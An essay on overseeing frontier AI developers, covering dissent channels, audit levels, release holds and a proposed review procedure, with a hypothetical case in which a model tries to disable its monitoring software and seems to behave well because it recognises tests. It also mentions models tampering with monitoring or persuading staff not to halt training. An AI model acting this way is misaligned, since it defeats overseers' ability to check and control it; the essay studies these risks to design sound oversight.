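In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) imagines that the US government has taken over the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at every kind of thinking. She wants the project's staff and contractors to have a dissent channel modelled on the NRC's DPO procedure, with its three-person panel, right of appeal and surrogates.

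She suggests choosing the panel from the project's internal auditors. In a private company, those auditors would work for the same employer as the people whose decision they were judging, so at least one panel member should come from outside the company.

Hastings-Woodhouse would also give dissenters stronger legal protection. US law protects government contractors who report "a substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, and California's SB 53 has a similar standard. A researcher who thinks a safety test is uninformative can't point to a specific danger, because her complaint is that nobody has looked for one properly. Hastings-Woodhouse favours a proposal to protect anyone who reasonably believes that speaking up makes a catastrophe less likely.

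*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) draws a similar recommendation from the Challenger, Three Mile Island and 737 MAX disasters. In all three, managers followed proper procedure when they overruled concerns that people had raised through the proper channels. The paper recommends that a developer record each safety objection, answer it in writing and send it to someone outside the management chain that is under pressure to release the model.

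The paper examines three disasters, so its cases can't show how often managers overrule a dissenter and turn out to be right. It acknowledges this limit and its lack of proof that the same drift occurs at AI developers. Still, a written answer takes so little work that the case for it doesn't need much evidence.

### How closely outsiders look

Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, founded the nonprofit AVERI to campaign for independent audits of AI developers (Kahn, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, 2026). An audit could mean three weeks with one model or several years inside a company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes four levels, so that readers know how much to rely on a result.

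| Level | Length | What auditors can use | What they could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months | The model's ordinary interface and some internal documents | Differences between the documents and what staff do |
| 2 | Months | Some of the model's internals, the full safety case, test logs and staff interviews | Faults outside the sample; long-running concealment |
| 3 | Years | Every model, and authority to examine any decision | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
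| 4 | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, several separate teams and short-notice inspections | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

They recommend level 1 for all leading developers and, as a near-term goal, level 2 for the most advanced. They roughly estimate that level 1 would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and level 2 would cost $1 million or more. In January 2026 they thought levels 3 and 4 were not yet feasible.

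Level 2 is the most useful for a review body. Auditors at that level repeat a sample of the company's own tests to check whether staff ran them as described, and read the records of release decisions. They also look beyond a single product, because a company's public chatbot may be safe while its staff may be using a more capable model with wider permissions.

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) compares audits of models with audits of a company's governance, such as its release rules and board oversight. According to the paper, findings about models go out of date fastest and getting them delays releases most, while findings about governance last longest and cost least. These are estimates rather than measurements, but they suggest that a small review body should spend much, but not all, of its time on governance.

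### Who checks from inside

In many large companies, an internal audit team checks how the company manages risk and reports to the board of directors instead of to senior managers. Schuett (2023) argues in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* that AI developers should have one too. The head of internal audit advises the board on how far to trust what the chief risk officer tells it about the size of the risks.

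Schuett gives four reasons why a developer's tests might mislead its board. Staff may fail to test for a dangerous ability. Laboratory results may not hold in ordinary use. The people who run the tests may also have built the model and want to release it. A model might learn to behave well only when it is being tested.

Internal auditors could look for all four problems, and Schuett thinks they could also take reports from whistleblowers. But he warns that senior managers often find informal ways to influence them, and that few people understand both auditing and AI. Brundage and colleagues don't think internal audit is independent enough to reassure outsiders by itself. Gomez and colleagues suggest a permanent head of audit who brings in outside specialists, which would ease the shortage of skills more than the lack of independence.

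### Who can stop a release

Barkett and colleagues want to separate the authority to halt a model from the authority to release it. An executive whose success depends on meeting a launch date should not be the only person who can postpone it. They would also require evidence of safety at each stage of a release, so that people urging caution don't have to prove danger.

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that any member of the technical staff be able to stop a training run by telling a designated senior colleague, who would stop it at once. She suggests that this colleague have no contact with the model, in case it has become persuasive enough to talk them out of stopping the run. The employee would have to justify the pause within an hour, and extending it would require approval from increasingly senior people, so a saboteur could abuse this power only briefly.

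She would also give her project's board a binding vote at major stages on whether to proceed. The argument against a veto in nuclear licensing is much weaker when applied to a pause of a few hours or days.

### A procedure that combines them

The procedure below combines these proposals with rules from older industries. None of the named works proposes it in this form, and no developer has tried it. It assumes a standing review body whose members the developer does not choose.

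| Step | Who acts | What they do | What they leave to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Safety case | Internal evaluators | Run the tests, list every one, including those they abandoned, and argue that the model is safe for a stated use | Judging whether their argument is good enough |
| 2. Audit | Review body | Repeats a sample of tests and traces how staff chose, changed or dropped them | Building a rival set of tests |
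| 3. Dissent | Any qualified employee | Writes an objection, which the evaluators attach to the safety case unedited | Deciding who is right |
| 4. Letter | Review body | Explains which claims the evidence supports and makes recommendations | Approving or forbidding the release |
| 5. Answer | A named executive | Accepts or rejects each recommendation in writing before deciding on the release | Lifting a hold |
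| 6. Hold | A safety officer who reports to the board | Has a week to stop or limit the release if the executive has rejected anything | Running the release |
| 7. Publication | Review body and developer | Publish the letter, the answer and the dissent within 30 days of the decision, marking any cuts | |

Before the review, the developer's internal auditors would confirm that the list of tests is complete, because a random sample from an incomplete list proves little. Afterwards, they would check that the developer carries out the recommendations it accepted, and report to the review body until the work is finished.

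A small sample will miss some faults. Suppose that a safety case relies on 40 tests, 4 of which are faulty, and the body repeats 8 chosen at random. The chance that it picks at least one faulty test is

1 − (32 × 31 × 30 × 29) ÷ (40 × 39 × 38 × 37) ≈ 61%.

Repeating 12 tests would raise the chance of including a faulty one to 78%. If only one test is faulty, a sample of 8 has a 20% chance of including it. The body should therefore also repeat the few tests that matter most to the conclusion, and any test an employee has challenged.

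Brundage and colleagues would give auditors more freedom than this, letting them choose their own measures and not merely confirm the company's. That view has merit, because a body that only repeats the developer's tests will miss whatever those tests miss. But a body that builds its own tests would soon become a second evaluation team, with its own results to defend and nobody to check them. A reasonable compromise is for the body to identify a missing test and agree in advance what result would count as failure. The developer's evaluators then run the test while the body watches.

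Attaching the dissent unedited prevents a manager from weakening it in a summary. If the dissenter wants to stay anonymous, a surrogate can submit the objection. An allegation that someone falsified a result should go to an investigator instead.

### A model that may have recognised its test

In a hypothetical case, a developer plans to release a model to its staff and customers that can carry out long computing tasks on its own. One danger is that the model will try to switch off the software that monitors it. The developer thinks it can manage this danger if the model tries in fewer than 1% of the tasks where it has the opportunity.

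On 1 March 2027, the internal evaluators finish a safety case based on 40 tests. In one test, the model tried to switch off the monitoring in 2 of 1,000 simulated tasks.

On 3 March a researcher files a dissent. She has read the model's written reasoning for 200 of the evaluation tasks, and in 60 of them the model wrote that the task looked like a test. She argues that it behaved well because it thought someone was checking. Her manager replies that it behaved just as well in the other 140. She answers that a model can recognise a test without writing that down.

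Suppose that the model recognises a share s of the tests and always behaves well when it does. If it misbehaves at a rate b when it thinks the work is real, the rate in the tests will be (1 − s) × b. Leaving sampling error aside, the rate in real work is therefore

b = 0.2% ÷ (1 − s).

If the model recognised only the 30% of tests it remarked on, b is about 0.3%, well under the limit. If it recognised 80%, b is 1%, and if it recognised 95%, b is 4%. The disagreement between the researcher and her manager therefore depends on whether the model recognised more than 80% of the tests, which nobody has measured.

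On 5 March the review body chooses 8 tests at random and adds the disputed one. When it repeats the disputed test, it gets almost the same result as the evaluators. This shows that the evaluators reported their result accurately, but it does not resolve the dissent, because a model that recognised the test the first time would probably recognise it again.

The review body also learns from the records that the evaluators had noticed the model's remarks in February. They left the remarks out of the safety case because the company had no rule about what to do with them.

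At the body's request, the evaluators show the model 400 task records, half from tests and half from real work, and ask it to pick out the tests. By 17 March they have found that it can identify 180 of the 200 tests. Spotting a test when asked is easier than noticing one unprompted, so s probably lies between 30% and 90%. That puts b between about 0.3% and 2%, a range that includes the company's limit.

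A better test would use copies of real tasks, which give the model fewer clues. The evaluators need until 30 April to prepare and run it. They and the body agree in writing that a rate above 1% will count as failure.

The body sends its letter on 24 March with three recommendations:

- The company should not let the model change monitoring software unless a person approves each change.
- The safety case should give the range of 0.3% to 2% instead of the single figure of 0.2%.
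- The company should finish the new test before it releases the model to customers.

The executive responsible for the release answers on 31 March. She accepts the first two recommendations and rejects the third, because customers cannot reach the company's monitoring software. Her rejection starts the one-week hold. The safety officer asks whether any customers would let the model manage their own security software, and learns that some would. He allows the release on 7 April on condition that the company blocks this use until the new results are in.

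On 30 April, the evaluators report that the model tried to switch off the monitoring in 6 of 500 copied tasks, or 1.2%. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.4% to 2.6%, so the true rate may be below the limit. But the claim has failed the test everyone agreed on, so both restrictions stay.

The public version appears on 7 May. It includes the researcher's dissent without her name but leaves out the details of the copied tasks, because later models might learn to recognise the test from them.

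The first test made the model look safer than it was, as the researcher had said. Her manager was right that the danger was well short of her worst case, although the model may have recognised some of the copied tasks too. The body would probably have missed the problem without the researcher, because the disputed test had only a one in five chance of being in the random sample and passed when the body repeated it.

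### Would it take too long?

In the invented case, 37 days pass between the safety case and the decision. A review at the pace of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards would take about twice as long, since the committee took an average of 2.4 months to get from the draft evaluation to its letter for early site permits. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, puts the median time a model stays the most capable at seven weeks, in a 2026 data insight on GPT-4's lead on Epoch's Capabilities Index. A developer that waited 2.4 months could therefore lose a typical lead before releasing the model. Gomez and colleagues cite a 2024 figure of roughly 110 days between major releases, and a 2.4-month review would take up two-thirds of that time.

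This is a strong objection to a slow review that only one company undergoes. It is weaker if all the leading developers face the same review, because each would lose about the same amount of time. A delay that makes a company lose its lead may also benefit the public.

Much of the work doesn't need to wait for a release. Brundage and colleagues would match the timing of each check to how fast its subject changes:

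- Auditors would examine governance, safety culture and security once or twice a year.
- A training run, a release or a serious incident would trigger a separate review.
- Software would continuously watch the settings and behaviour of models in use, and alert the auditors to changes.

Auditors' conclusions would also lapse when the facts behind them changed. If a company relaxed a filter that its safety case relied on, the earlier finding would not count until someone had checked it again.

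With the standing checks already done, the pre-release review could focus on the new safety case and any dissents. Employees should also be able to file dissents at any time. If the invented researcher had been able to object in February, when the evaluators first noticed the model's remarks, they might have finished the better test before the release.

Continuous software monitoring can't replace the letter, however. It can detect that a filter has changed or that a model is refusing fewer requests, but it would not have detected that a test was unrealistic, because nothing had changed.

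### Leaks and repeated work

A developer may fear that reviewers will reveal how it trains its models or let someone steal them. Brundage and colleagues suggest that reviewers work on the developer's premises or on its own monitored computers, and that only some reviewers see the most sensitive material. Gomez and colleagues discuss similar limits, including access that expires. A more ambitious approach is to run tests inside protected hardware, so that the developer can't see the reviewers' questions and the reviewers can't copy the model. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried this, but only with small systems that were not in commercial use.

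The review body needs test records, decision records and interviews more than a model's design. METR's evaluators at Anthropic already work without seeing the architecture. Some risk of leaking confidential information remains, especially if the same reviewers visit competing developers and unintentionally carry ideas between them. The body could reduce this risk by assigning different people to each company's most sensitive material.

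The procedure also deliberately repeats some work, including 9 of the 40 tests in the invented case. This is worthwhile mainly because evaluators have more reason to report a test carefully if they know someone may repeat it. Further duplication wastes time and can confuse a board. Schuett describes "assurance fatigue", in which directors receive so many separate reports that they lose track of what nobody has checked. He recommends that internal and outside auditors use the same terms, share findings and, where appropriate, combine their reports.

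A shared summary is sensible for facts, such as which tests each group ran, but would be a mistake for conclusions. Auditors who have to agree on one text may leave out the points they disagree on, which are the ones directors most need to know.

### Enough reviewers, and who pays them

The small number of experts is a serious constraint, but the body would not need many of them. Suppose that it covers six developers, each with a major release every 110 days. That makes about 20 reviews a year. If each takes five people five weeks, and a person works 45 weeks a year, the body needs

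20 × 25 ÷ 45 ≈ 11 full-time reviewers.

The standing audits would need more people, perhaps doubling the total. Finding about 20 good reviewers is possible, but it is much harder if none can have ties to the companies. Brundage and colleagues note that many experts own shares in AI developers. They would bar lead auditors from owning shares in a company they audit, but let recent employees do narrow technical jobs under someone else's direction. They would also train academics, who often already have the technical skills.

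The field is small. The paper lists authors from three of the four organisations that OpenAI later chose as assessors (METR, Apollo Research and Transluce), although they did not write on behalf of their employers.

Developers may also influence reviewers through money. Brundage and colleagues warn that an auditor who hopes for more work, or for continued access, has a reason to be lenient. They want audit firms to avoid relying heavily on any one client, and reviewers to wait before moving between an audit firm and a company it audits. They also propose that an official body inspect auditors, as the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board does for the auditors of listed American companies. The official body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation or have a second auditor repeat the work.

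Even AVERI, which campaigns for independent audits, raised part of its $7.5 million from employees of AI companies, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. Brundage says these donors want more accountability. That is plausible, since employees can disagree with their employers, but a review body should not need to rely on its donors wanting accountability.

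The safest arrangement would be for all developers to pay a fixed fee into a common fund, and for a public authority to appoint the body's members for single, staggered terms. A company could then neither dismiss nor reward its reviewers. It could still mislead them, and a level 2 audit is not designed to catch determined fraud, so an employee who knows of fraud needs a safe way to report it to the regulator.

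### How far the nuclear comparison goes

Much of this procedure comes from nuclear regulation, but AI differs from nuclear power in important ways. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. They most often cite four differences: AI is software, which is harder to monitor than uranium; it changes faster; private companies control it; and people disagree about how dangerous it is.

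Hatz thinks the comparison is still useful, because even a precedent that nobody could copy can supply concepts or serve as a warning about what will fail. She finds the works on domestic safety regulation fairly optimistic about adapting the methods of nuclear and aviation regulators. Her review covers what scholars have proposed, so it can't show that their proposals would work.

The rules about who replies to whom probably transfer best, because they deal with how people behave in organisations, which differs less between the two industries than the technology does. An executive can reply in writing to a letter about a valve or a language model, and a researcher in either industry can fear for her career.

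The standards for judging a safety case transfer much less well to AI. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that the NRC expects a reactor's designers to show that a large-scale core meltdown would happen less than once in 10,000 years. AI developers have no agreed limit like this and no reliable way to calculate the figure. Hastings-Woodhouse doubts that anyone can yet write a complete safety case for a model much more advanced than today's, and concludes that developers would probably have to pause.

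A review body can tell the executive that the evidence does not support a claim, but if no better evidence is possible, someone still has to decide whether to go ahead without it. Members of the body may disagree about the danger more than nuclear engineers would, so each should be able to attach a separate opinion to the body's letter.

A reactor also stays much the same for years after its review, whereas a developer can change a model in an afternoon. The letter therefore has to state which model version, permissions and safeguards it covers.

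### If the body oversees a regulator

A government might want the same body to check an AI regulator, such as the EU's AI Office. The body would read the regulator's evaluation of a developer instead of the developer's own safety case, and any dissents would come from the regulator's staff. The body should mostly sample past decisions, including both approvals and refusals, because reviewing every pending one would add a second delay to each release.

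A review body at a regulator would send its letter to the regulator's head, who may have no superior with the power to stop a decision. Publication would matter more than it does at a company, and the letter should go to the legislature at the same time. A short hold would still make sense before an irreversible decision, such as permission to publish a dangerous model's weights (the numbers that let anyone run it).

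The body would also need a legal right to see what developers had given the regulator. Otherwise the regulator could cite a company's trade secrets as grounds for refusing to explain a decision. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board's dispute with the Energy Department suggests that a court or some other authority must be able to enforce that right. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends the Defense Board as a model for choosing the technical experts on her own project's board. But the Defense Board's empty seats are a reason to let members stay until their successors arrive.

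The same reviewers should not examine both a developer's safety case and the regulator's later approval of it, because they would be judging a decision that relied partly on their own letter. The body could divide its members into two panels, but people who share an office and a chairman tend to miss the same things. For the most dangerous models, it would be better for a separate team, perhaps from another country, to do the second review and reach its own view before reading the first letter.
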